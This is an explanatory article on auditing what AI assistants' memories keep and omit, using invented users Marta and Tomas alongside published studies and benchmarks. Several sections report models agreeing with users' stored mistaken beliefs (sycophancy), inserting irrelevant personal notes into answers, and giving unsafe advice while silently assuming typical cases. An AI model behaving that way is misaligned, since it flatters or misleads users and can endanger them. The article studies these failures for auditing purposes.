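Someone who uses an assistant in English and another language can run a small test. She writes down 20 similar facts, such as the opening hours of 20 shops, and tells the assistant ten in each language. A week later she checks the memory page, then asks for all 20 facts in both languages. If an entry exists but the assistant finds it only when she asks in English, the fault is in retrieval. She should also check whether any English entries have lost a distinction that her other language makes, such as whether an aunt is her mother's sister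 or her father's.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

The best evidence that a model's summaries can depend on whom they describe comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a male and a female version of each. The two versions differed only in the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Rickman excluded records that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

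Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. Two were from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) and two were older (BART and T5). Rickman counted words related to four themes in the summaries. Since the two versions of each record used those words equally often, any systematic difference between their summaries had to come from the summarizing.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Gemma, difference for men | Llama 3, difference for men |
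|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% | −0.6% |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% | −0.6% |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% | −0.5% |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 0.0% | −1.3% |

Gemma's first three differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. The older models, BART and T5, fell in between. BART used 5.7% more subjective words for men than for women, but neither model showed a reliable gender difference on health.

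Gemma's summaries for men and women differ modestly on average, but some individual summaries lost a lot of detail. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of an identical record for a woman mentioned "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It often began a woman's summary by describing the text instead of the person.

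Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men instead of omitting them for women. Across all four models, about 1.6 million checks for medical terms found only 18 invented terms, so the differences came mainly from omissions.

An assistant's memory is also a model's summary of a person, so this finding is a good reason to check it for the same fault. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Claude has the fault, because the two 2024 models were small by current standards and summarized professionals' notes, not users' own remarks. Llama 3's result also shows the fault isn't inevitable, although Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material based on Wikipedia.

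An auditor can adapt the method by opening two new accounts and entering the same 40 facts in the same words in each, changing only the user's name and gender. Suppose ten facts survive in only one account, and nine of those are in the man's. If each of the ten were equally likely to survive in either account, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in about 1 test in 47. A model's notes vary from run to run, so the auditor should also compare two accounts with the same name and gender. If those two accounts differ just as much, the first result is not evidence that gender affects what the assistant remembers.

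### People who appear only in someone else's memory

Users' memories often identify other real people, as Garimella found. Those people usually can't see the entries and may not know that they exist.

Suppose Marta finally tells Claude about her father's move and adds that her brother is stalling on the fees. Claude might save "Brother is avoiding paying for father's care". Her brother might say that he is between jobs and has promised to pay from January. The entry is fairly well supported under the definition of grounding, because Marta said something close to it. But she is the only source, and the next time she asks for help with a family email, Claude could write to her brother as if he were shirking.

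Marta should go through Claude's memory one person at a time. She can mark each entry as something she saw, something she heard from someone else, her own opinion or Claude's inference, then read all the entries about that person together. If a nurse at the care home appears three times, each time for being late with the medicine, the entries may all be true and still give a misleading impression of the nurse. People tend to mention carers and colleagues to an assistant when something has gone wrong.

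If speech recognition mishears one colleague's accent more than the others', the meeting notes will give a less complete record of that colleague's work. After a few meetings, Marta could ask each participant to list the three most important things they said, then compare how many of each person's points are in the notes. The lists should come from the speakers because Marta may have missed the same remarks the software did.

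A fuller record of other people isn't always better. Marta's brother may prefer that Claude knows nothing about his job. The test for a gap takes into account her choices but not his, so she should note his preference beside the fact.

If he lives in the EU, the right of access covers personal data about him, even in somebody else's account, but it would be awkward to use. He would have to suspect that the entry exists, and the company would have to find him among Marta's notes, where he may be only "brother". Under the law, giving him a copy must also not adversely affect the rights of others, and Marta has a strong interest in keeping her chats private. In practice, he depends on Marta to check and correct the entry.

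### Shared accounts

When two people use one account, the assistant may treat them as a single user. Suppose Jonas's mother borrows his account to ask about her pension. Claude could save "Retired" beside "Works in sales", or replace the older entry with the newer one and lose a correct fact about Jonas.

When two people share an account, the assistant may also remember a much smaller share of the facts about the person who uses it less. If Claude holds 30 of Jonas's 40 facts and 2 of his mother's 10, coverage is 64% for the account but 20% for her. The reference list therefore needs a column for who said each fact, and each person should write their own part. An entry attached to the wrong person counts as missing for its owner and as an error for the other user.

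Shared accounts can also distort a comparison between groups. A donated export shows what was typed but not who typed it. If older people more often use a younger relative's account, some facts about them will be stored in the assistant's memory for that account, and a study that sorts accounts by the holder's age will miss those facts.

Sharing also affects what people say. Jonas's mother might not ask about a lump she has found if her son could read the chat.

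### What users leave out themselves

Some people avoid a subject or open a temporary chat because they are afraid of who might see what they write. For example, someone using a work account may not mention her pregnancy before she has told her employer. She chose to leave it out, but she might have liked help planning her leave.

Carter's distinction between chosen and imposed silences is hard to apply to her. An auditor could mark such facts "withheld" and list them with the untold events, outside the coverage score. The withheld facts still belong in a comparison between groups, because the people with the most to fear will probably withhold the most. If two groups each have 50 facts they would like an assistant to know, and one withholds 5 while the other withholds 20, an assistant that keeps 60% of what it is told has 60% coverage for both. But its memories hold 54% of the facts the first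 group wanted it to know, and 36% of those the second group did.

Mojarad and Tang cite research by Mengesha and colleagues in which African Americans reported that recognition errors made them feel the technology wasn't made for them, and that they changed how they spoke to be understood. An audit of the resulting transcripts would find fewer errors than their natural speech would have produced.

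That research covers being misheard but not fear of exposure. The collections of donated memories can't measure this fear, because topics that people avoided don't appear in their exports. People who agree to give researchers their chat history are also probably less worried about privacy than average. A general privacy survey wouldn't show how much people hold back either, since people who say they are worried may still tell an assistant about their health.

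A more useful survey would ask about recent behaviour. In the past month, did you decide not to tell your assistant something that would have helped it answer? Did you use a temporary chat, and was that to keep something private or to get a fresh start? Who were you worried might see it, such as the company, your employer or someone at home? To compare groups, an auditor can ask how many times this happened without asking about the subject, so people don't have to reveal what they were hiding.

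## Testing whether a gap changes the assistant's answers

Claude's memory lacks 16 of the 40 facts on Marta's list, but some of the missing facts might never change what Claude tells her. If Claude would recommend the same train whether or not it knew her brother's job, that gap does no harm when she books a trip. To find out whether a gap affects Claude's behaviour, an auditor has to add the missing fact and see whether the answers change.

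### The same kinds of question under four conditions

Tomas, another invented user, is allergic to peanuts, and his assistant hasn't saved this. He writes 160 ordinary requests for recipes, snacks and restaurant orders without mentioning the allergy. He divides them at random into four sets of 40, so that no set is likely to be much harder than the others, and runs each set under a different condition.

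| Condition | Unsafe suggestions in 40 answers | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory as it is | 14 | Shows how the assistant behaves with the gap |
| Memory with the allergy added | 2 | Shows whether filling the gap helps |
| Memory as it is, allergy typed into each request | 1 | Shows whether the model can use the fact at all |
| No memory | 10 | Shows whether the rest of the memory helps or hurts |

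Adding the allergy cuts unsafe suggestions from 35% to 5%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The 95% interval is:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/40 + 0.05 × 0.95/40)

This gives a range of roughly 14 to 46 points. The formula is a little crude for a count as small as 2, but a method designed for small counts gives nearly the same range, 13 to 46. The gap clearly affects the answers, but Tomas can't tell whether it spoils about one in seven or nearly half.

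The formula applies because each condition has its own requests. If Tomas reused the same 40 requests, he would have to count how many answers changed between conditions. That comparison can detect smaller effects, but the assistant might find its earlier answers in the chat history.

Typing the allergy into the request helps show whether a failure comes from the model or from retrieval. If the suggestions were still unsafe, the model would be failing to use the fact, and saving it would help little. If typing the allergy worked but saving it didn't, retrieval would probably be at fault. Here typing and saving work about equally well, so Tomas can save the allergy and stop repeating it.

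The assistant did slightly better, by 10 points, with no memory than with its existing memory. This may be because the notes record a love of Thai food but nothing about peanuts. The interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 30, though, so it could easily be luck. Tomas would need about 330 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

He should turn off the search of old chats, then run the set that uses the memory with the gap and the set that uses no memory before he adds the allergy. Otherwise the assistant could learn about the allergy from the requests in which he typed it. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this because they can read existing memories without adding new ones. Some products delete saved entries when memory is turned off, so he should copy them first.

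He should also define "unsafe" in advance and have someone who doesn't know which condition produced each answer score them. An answer that begins by asking about allergies is very different from one that recommends satay. *AgentHabit* (2026), which compares how AI agents handle everyday tasks, has useful categories for these differences. The agent may ask and wait, answer while asking, state its assumption, leave out the part that depends on the missing fact, or assume something without saying so, which is the dangerous case for Tomas.

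In their study of memory systems, Yuan and colleagues used two of the four conditions, answering each LoCoMo question with and without memory. A model then labeled memory's effect on the answer as beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral. In the best setup, memory improved 79% of the answers. With extracted facts and keyword search, it improved 46%, and 29% stayed the same. Tomas can use the same labels, but he shouldn't expect such large benefits, because LoCoMo's questions are about details of particular conversations, which a model can hardly guess, while any model can write a recipe without knowing who will eat it.

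### Advice for the average person

Most people can eat peanuts, so a model with no information about Tomas's allergy will probably produce a plan for someone who can. If models default to the typical case, gaps should do the most harm to people who differ from it.

Real conversations suggest that advice that is safe for most people is often unsafe for the person asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. A model rated each answer by itself, then again with a profile built from the user's earlier chats. About one in four conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe once the model had the profile. Fitness advice changed the most, from one of the safest-looking categories to one of the riskiest. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives similar examples of advice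 rated 5 out of 7 for a generic user but only 2 or 3 for a particular vulnerable user.

This shows where a missing fact could matter, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella re-rated answers ChatGPT had already given. ChatGPT might have given the same advice even if it had seen the profile. A judge that has just read a list of illnesses may also be more likely to flag dangers.

In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) wrote 30 requests for advice and invented ten people to make them. They tested five models with no information about the person and with a short memory containing the person's name, age, gender, situation, life stage and roles, and the first line of their health record. The ranges below cover the five models.

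| | No memory | Short memory |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant unknowns mentioned per answer | 1.75–2.55 | 1.09–2.18 |
| Answers with invented information | 0–1% | 3.7–11.7% |
| Answers with harmful advice | 4.7–19.0% | 2.0–13.0% |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 2.95–3.30 | 3.15–3.94 |

With a partial memory, every model mentioned fewer of the things it didn't know and invented more, but also gave less harmful advice. The line from the health record may partly explain the safer advice, because it is the part of the memory most likely to prevent harm. Claude's default memory of Marta, by contrast, contains plenty about her work and nothing about her health, so she can't assume that it makes advice safer.

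Inventing a fact also isn't quite the same as assuming the typical case. *iPrefBench* (2026) comes closer to examining such assumptions. It analyzes tasks that two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, failed while operating a phone for a user. Sometimes the agent recognized that the user hadn't specified something and guessed without asking. Other times it didn't recognize that there was a choice to make. Suggesting peanut butter to Tomas without considering allergies would be the second kind of failure.

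None of these studies tested whether the assistant's unstated assumptions match what most people want. A test would need to compare the effects of leaving out common and rare facts. If the assumptions do match, leaving out that a user is vegan should change many more menus than leaving out that she eats meat.

Auditors don't have to test every gap. For each request, Litvak and Liu marked two or three facts whose absence could change whether the advice was safe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon. Marta should test facts like these first.

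A model might also treat a blank as a "no". Suppose the notes mention Tomas's asthma and his knee operation but no allergy. The model may infer that he has none, as a nurse might if he left only the allergy line of a form blank. This is only a hypothesis, but Tomas could test it by asking "Do I have any allergies?" in 40 new chats with the asthma and knee entries in the notes and 40 with them removed. If the model answers "no" more often with those entries present, it is treating the missing allergy entry as evidence that he has no allergies.

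### Notes that turn up in unrelated answers

Suppose 18 of Claude's 24 memory entries on Marta are about her work. When she asks how to spend a free Saturday, Claude suggests two hours on her grant report followed by a walk, because it has few notes about her family and hobbies to draw on instead.

There is good evidence that models bring stored facts into answers where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a set of 4 to 16 memories about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memories came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. Another 200 tested sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stored beliefs when the question needs an objective answer. In the last 100, a good answer had to use the memories, so a model couldn't do well by ignoring them.

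| Model | Unrelated memory affected the answer | Sycophancy | Relevant memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

In the first two columns of results, a model fails a case if any of its three answers fails, so the percentages are higher than the chance that a single answer fails. For a model with the median leakage rate of 53%, the average chance per answer is between 22% and 53%. For sycophancy, it is between about 72% and 98%.

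Pulipaka and colleagues also searched for cases that made models fail and kept the ones that several models failed, so their scores don't show how often Marta's own assistant will do this. The newest models they tested date from late 2025. But the memories do seem to cause the failures. When the researchers swapped the memories at random between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its earlier level.

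The benchmark takes the memory store as given, so it doesn't test the effect of omissions. A model that mentions Marta's grant report in an answer about her Saturday might do the same even if it had a complete record of her hobbies.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call this problem over-personalization. They asked 1,700 questions based on the long conversations in LoCoMo. When a question had nothing to do with the user's recorded interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory for avoiding needless personal references. With four kinds of memory, it scored between 38 and 78. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a model without memory has hardly anything personal to mention. Still, the researchers identified a plausible cause. The memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the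 question, after allowing for length. (Attention is the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it writes.)

Neither benchmark varies how much of the store is about work, so it is still a hypothesis that a work-heavy store makes the assistant treat every question as being about work. Marta could test it with two spare accounts that each hold 24 entries. One would have 18 about work and 6 about the rest of her life, and the other would have the reverse. She would ask both accounts the same 40 questions about weekends, presents and family, and count the answers that bring up work.

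She should read the reasons in each answer as well as the recommendation. *DRIFTLENS* (Reddy, 2026) compared how four models reasoned about open questions with and without a stored user attribute, such as age, occupation or disability. The attribute changed which values the models appealed to by more than the measured noise, even when the final answers were fluent and plausible. Claude might recommend a quiet Saturday to both a nurse and a lawyer, but cite the nurse's health and the lawyer's productivity as the reasons.

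### Corrections that never reach the notes

A memory can keep what a user believed and lose the remark that corrected it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this loss in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated short conversations in which a user states a plausible but mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a question where relying on that belief would lead to the wrong answer. The model saw either the full conversation or notes made from it by one of three memory systems.

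The table shows the results for moral questions. Each figure is the share of questions that the model answered correctly with no context but got wrong, in the user's direction, when given the conversation or the notes.

| What happened in the conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supported the user's mistake | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
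| The assistant objected | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant objected and the user conceded | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Mem0 took notes mainly on what the user said, so the assistant's objection made almost no difference. Once the user admitted the mistake, the correction usually reached the notes. Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that covered both speakers, which reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8% in the basic version of the test. This suggests that the problem was more what the notes left out than how short they were.

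This is the best evidence that an omission from a memory can change later answers, but omission doesn't explain the whole effect. The rate also rose, from 12.6% to 21.4%, when the researchers supplied the full conversation, with nothing missing, under the instructions normally used for memories. The effect was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, probably because they leave a model less room to defer to the user than moral questions do. On those questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 1.1% with the full conversation and between 2.6% and 3.7% with notes.

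If Claude tells Marta that ordinary soy sauce contains wheat, she can apply this finding by replying "So soy sauce isn't safe for me" instead of "OK, thanks". Claude may take notes differently from Mem0, but it is more likely to save a correction she puts in her own words.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with 38 students' real conversations. They gave models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and measured the share of answers that found no fault with the user. A condensed profile of the student raised this share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly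 with either, which suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, so the missing detail may not be the cause of their larger effect.

A single wrong note can affect factual answers too. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a mistaken memory, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

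Saving the correction doesn't always solve the problem. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that when a store held both the old and the new version of a fact, a similarity search returned the old one 53% of the time. *STALE* (2026), which tested models on 400 scenarios about outdated memories, found that they could recognize a memory as out of date and still not act on the update. The best model scored 55.2%, according to *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026). If Marta's old deadline is still in the store beside the new one, she should delete the old one.

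People may also stop correcting the assistant. In interviews for *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational companion, nine participants said that their corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped making them. Another participant had mentioned some activities as occasional and found that the companion described them as regular habits.

### When the answers shape the next notes

If Claude keeps bringing up the grant report, Marta may talk about it more. If she does, Claude will have more remarks about work to save and fewer about anything else, so its next answers will focus even more on work.

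A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of Marta's remarks that concern work and w the share of Claude's notes that do. Suppose that s would be half without any influence from Claude, that Claude's answers pull it towards w with strength a, and that Claude is twice as likely to save a fact about work as any other fact. Then:

s = 0.5(1 − a) + aw

w = 2s / (1 + s)

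With no pull (a = 0), 67% of the notes are about work. That share settles at about 72% with a pull of 0.3 and about 82% with a pull of 0.6. So unless the pull is strong, most of the imbalance comes from selective note-taking, and fixing the note-taking would help more than breaking the loop.

Nobody has measured the full loop, in which personalized answers change what people tell an assistant, which changes its notes and then its later answers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports a randomized trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model received a summary of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a survey, and a third's received nothing. Most changes over the five days came from repeated use, not personalization, but the personalized models did affect how people sought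 advice and shared information. None of the trial's five research questions covered whether those changes altered the notes and then the later answers.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that an assistant's feedback loop could be tighter than a social media feed's, because the assistant can shape much more of the next exchange around the user's latest reply. This argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence. The paper also acknowledges that feedback can correct a pattern as well as strengthen it, as when Marta tells Claude to stop mentioning work at weekends.

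Agents that learn from their own past tasks provide better evidence of errors spreading through memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compares a driving agent that stored its own imperfect runs with one that stored corrected versions. The agent with uncorrected runs performed worse from the start because it imitated its earlier mistakes.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can remain after the note that caused it is deleted. A bad lesson in the note leads the agent to act wrongly. The record of those actions stays in the store, and the agent later draws the same bad lesson from it. In four comparisons, agents that discarded each lesson after using it did better than agents that kept their lessons. The largest difference was in simulated housework, where one model succeeded at 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the lessons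 and 26.7% when it kept them. The smallest difference was about three points. The evidence that errors returned in new lessons is weaker, since it consists of associations between old lessons and new ones.

An error deleted from an assistant's notes about a person could return if old chats still reflect it. Deleting a note that Marta eats wheat doesn't remove Claude's old pasta suggestions from her chats, so she should check the memory page again a week later.

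### Whether a partial memory is worse than none

Some of this evidence suggests that Marta would be better off with memory switched off. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), models without memory failed 19.3% of sycophancy tests, while models with memory failed roughly 37.5% to 44.9%, even though the memories were truthful records of the user. Filling gaps wouldn't necessarily help. When Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the whole dialogue instead of notes, its accuracy on objective questions was 30.6%, compared with 49.1% without memory.

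But those tests use questions for which the user's beliefs are irrelevant, so memory can do little except harm. In Litvak and Liu's tests, which used requests for personal advice, memory made the advice less harmful and the answers more useful. This suggests that whether memory helps depends on the question. Marta could turn memory off, or use a private chat that doesn't read it, when she wants to know whether an argument is sound, and leave it on when she wants dinner suggestions.

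An assistant can also avoid irrelevant memories by showing the model fewer memories, but this creates new gaps. Pulipaka and colleagues showed models only memories sufficiently similar to the question. With the strictest similarity threshold, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%.

A capable model could make many gaps harmless by asking the user about them, but so far even strong models seldom do. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use a computer for simulated users, who often leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something the user had already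 stated.

Asking about a missing requirement didn't guarantee that agents would meet it, either. On those tasks, agents that asked met the requirement in 10 of 33 cases. On tasks where the agent had to do something for the user, they met it in 14 of 20. The simulated users couldn't always supply what the agent needed, and agents asked more often on harder tasks, so these figures may understate how well asking would work with a real person.

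Litvak and Liu also gave Claude Sonnet 4 the answers to its own questions. With an ordinary memory, the usefulness of its advice then fell slightly, from 3.72 to 3.61 out of 5. When the prompt also listed the kinds of information about the person that might be missing, usefulness rose from 3.57 to 3.67. The changes are small, but they suggest that asking questions helps a model only if its prompt lists what might be missing.

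Tomas should therefore record how often his assistant asks about allergies. If it had asked before 12 of the 14 unsafe suggestions, the gap would mostly have meant a few seconds of extra typing, and he could reasonably decide to accept it, although the other two suggestions could still have put him in hospital.

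## Estimating the gaps nobody has listed

Tomas could test the effect of the missing peanut allergy because he already knew it was missing. A reference list has the same limit. If Marta forgot to put her nephew on hers, the list won't help her notice that Claude has no record of him. Other methods can estimate how much she has overlooked or suggest where to look, but each rests on assumptions she should check first.

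### Planting facts

Marta can plant facts to find out how often Claude loses what she tells it. She writes down 30 things she has never mentioned, such as her bicycle's tyre size and her brother's birthday, and works them into her chats over several weeks. Later she looks for each one on the memory page. The facts should be true, because Claude may use them, and worth keeping, because a good memory would leave out trivia.

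Suppose all 30 facts survive. If Claude loses each fact with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. An assistant that loses one fact in ten would therefore still get a perfect score in about 4% of audits. By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 30 facts, that limit is 10%. Marta would need 300 facts, all of them surviving, to lower it to 1%. If she found one loss among her 30, the limit would rise from 10% to about 15%.

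The rule assumes that Claude keeps or loses each fact independently. If she plants ten facts in each of three chats, and Claude either takes good notes on a chat or doesn't, her test is closer to three trials than 30. Three successes in three trials are compatible with a loss rate of up to 63%, so she should plant one fact per chat.

She also has to assume that planted facts are as hard to keep as natural ones, and they are probably easier. People tend to plant a fact in a clean sentence of its own, but mention real ones halfway through a request about something else. Notes did well under such conditions in An's artificial conversations, where each planted fact matched exactly one note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a similar test, in which researchers wrote medical consultations and listed the facts in each. A model that saw only the transcripts recovered 646 of the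 650 facts. This count leaves out 3 of the 30 consultations because the model's list failed a check. The model's lists were also longer than the researchers', so it wasn't selective in the way an assistant's memory is.

Marta can make her test harder by varying how she states the facts. She could state ten outright, mention ten in passing while asking for something else, and only imply the last ten, as in "Thursday's no good, I've got my second-years". She should also spread the facts across the classes she used to measure coverage. Then she can compare the result with her reference list, where Claude had 24 of the 32 facts its rules allow, or 75%. If Claude keeps 29 of the 30 planted facts, she made them too easy and shouldn't use them to estimate what it loses in ordinary use.

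### Comparing two separate lists

Marta can't use planted facts to learn about events she never thought to mention. She can estimate how many of those there are with capture–recapture, a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists use the same method with two lists of patients instead of two catches.

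Suppose Marta's diary for the year yields 60 family events. Her brother, who hasn't seen it, lists 50, and 30 events are on both lists. Her diary therefore has 60% of the events on his list. If his list is a fair sample of everything that happened, her diary also has about 60% of all the events, and the total is 60/0.6, or 100. As a formula:

total = (events on the first list × events on the second) / events on both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

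Together, the lists contain 80 different events, so about 20 are on neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses official and church records to calculate the number of deaths missing from both directly. It multiplies the deaths found only in one source by those found only in the other, then divides by those found in both. For Marta, this gives 30 × 20 / 30, which is also 20.

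With lists this short, chance affects the estimate. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applies the method to two patient databases, uses an adjusted formula that adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end. For Marta, this formula gives an estimate of 99 events in total, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 115, so between 4 and 35 events could be on neither list.

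The hepatitis study lists four conditions for a sound estimate. Both lists must cover the same closed set, so Marta and her brother have to agree on the dates and on what counts as a family event. They must be able to match entries reliably. If they miss five matches, such as "Dad's fall" and "A&E, 3 March", the estimate rises from 100 to 120. The lists must also be independent, which they aren't if her brother rings her for ideas. Every event must also have the same chance of getting onto a given list.

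Families will nearly always break the last condition, because people are much more likely to remember a funeral than a phone call about a parking permit. The table shows how badly this can distort the estimate. Within each row, the two lists are independent.

| | Events that happened | In the diary | On her brother's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking events | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Ordinary events | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
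| All events | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 50 and 30 as before, so the formula still gives 100, but 200 events happened and 120 of them are on neither list. Both lists favour the same striking events, so they have many matches, which lower the estimate and make the lists seem nearly complete. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the general problem, in which lists become positively dependent because some people are more likely than others to be recorded. By contrast, if Marta's diary is mostly about their father and her brother's list is mostly about his children, there will be few matches and the estimate will be too high.

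Nobody can detect either problem from two lists alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that researchers can't directly test whether the lists are independent or whether every case has the same chance of being recorded. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, but it found only one study that had used three.

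Marta can reduce the error by estimating striking and ordinary events separately. In the example, this gives exactly 40 and 160, but the second estimate rests on only three matches, so its margin of error is very large. If she has a third list that isn't independent, such as a calendar she copies into her diary, she should merge the two, as the Bohol researchers did with two closely linked official registers. In most families, "about 20 missing" is best read as "at least 20".

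She can then compare the list and the estimated total with Claude's memory. If it holds 16 of the 80 listed events, it covers 20% of them. It might hold none, some or all of the estimated 20 unlisted events, so it covers between 16% and 36% of the estimated 100. The lower end is more likely, since Marta probably didn't tell Claude about events she didn't think worth writing in her diary.

### Checking calendars, photographs and messages

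Capture–recapture estimates how many events are missing but doesn't identify any of them. To identify them, Marta needs records she made for other purposes, such as calendar entries, photographs and messages. Instead of reading them all, she can look for weeks with nothing in the memory and for people who appear often in her life but never in Claude's notes.

Some weeks can be empty by chance. Suppose an assistant's memory has 40 dated entries covering 20 weeks, an average of two a week. If the entries fell at random, any given week would be empty about 14% of the time, so two or three empty weeks would be normal. Three in a row would be more suspicious, because the chance of such a run anywhere in the 20 weeks is below 5%. Real entries come in clusters, which makes gaps more common than this, but a three-week gap is still worth checking against the calendar.

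To find people the memory leaves out, she can list the ten people she messages most and search it for each of them. If her brother is second on the list and Claude has no entry about him, she has found a gap she might never have thought of while writing down facts about herself.

Historians compare sources in much the same way, and they also read a single record for what its writer took for granted. For example, Fuentes drew her conclusion about women walking in Bridgetown at night from a boy's choice of disguise. If Claude's memory contains the entry "Back at work on 12 October", Marta must have been away before then, and her messages from the previous week would show that she was moving her father into the care home.

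A historian would also ask why each source exists, because each one leaves things out. Calendars record appointments but few unplanned events. People photograph birthdays more than hospital visits, and they seldom text the people they live with. An event missing from the memory, the calendar and the photographs may therefore still have happened.

Prompts at random times avoid some of this selection. Marta sets her phone to go off at five unpredictable moments a day for two weeks, and each time she writes down what she is doing and who she is with. Psychologists call this experience sampling. Since she doesn't choose the moments, dull activities get onto the list as easily as memorable ones. Something that takes up 5% of her waking time has only about a 3% chance of being missed by all 70 prompts, so the list will include the evenings she spends on her father's paperwork. But a one-hour event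 has about a 73% chance of being missed, and a doctor's phone call with a diagnosis is much shorter than that, so the list will probably leave it out.

### Asking a model what is missing

If Marta asks Claude, "What don't you know about me?", the answer may jog her memory, but it won't show what the memory store has missed. The store has no record of the facts that failed to get into it, so a model that sees only the store can't tell whether Marta has no nephew or has one who was never recorded. Claude might sensibly answer that it has no information about her hobbies or relatives, but it would base that answer on what people's lives usually contain.

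A model may also treat the blank as a "no", as Tomas suspected. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Absence Is Evidence*, using records that never mentioned the item in question. The right answer was "no" if the record was complete for the scope of the question, and "unknown" if it wasn't. With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in 40.8% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B in 37.2% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Haiku's rate to 12.4%.

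The models did worst when a record was incomplete but not explicitly marked as incomplete. In those cases, Claude Haiku gave the right answer at most 28% of the time under the four main prompts. An assistant's memory is this kind of record. Larger models may do better than these small ones, but Marta can easily add "This list is incomplete" when she gives an assistant a copy of her notes.

A model can do more if it sees the source as well as the memory. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on a very simple form of this comparison. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed the models both versions, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the models from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of the missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

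| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2026 rerun | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 | 81.1 |

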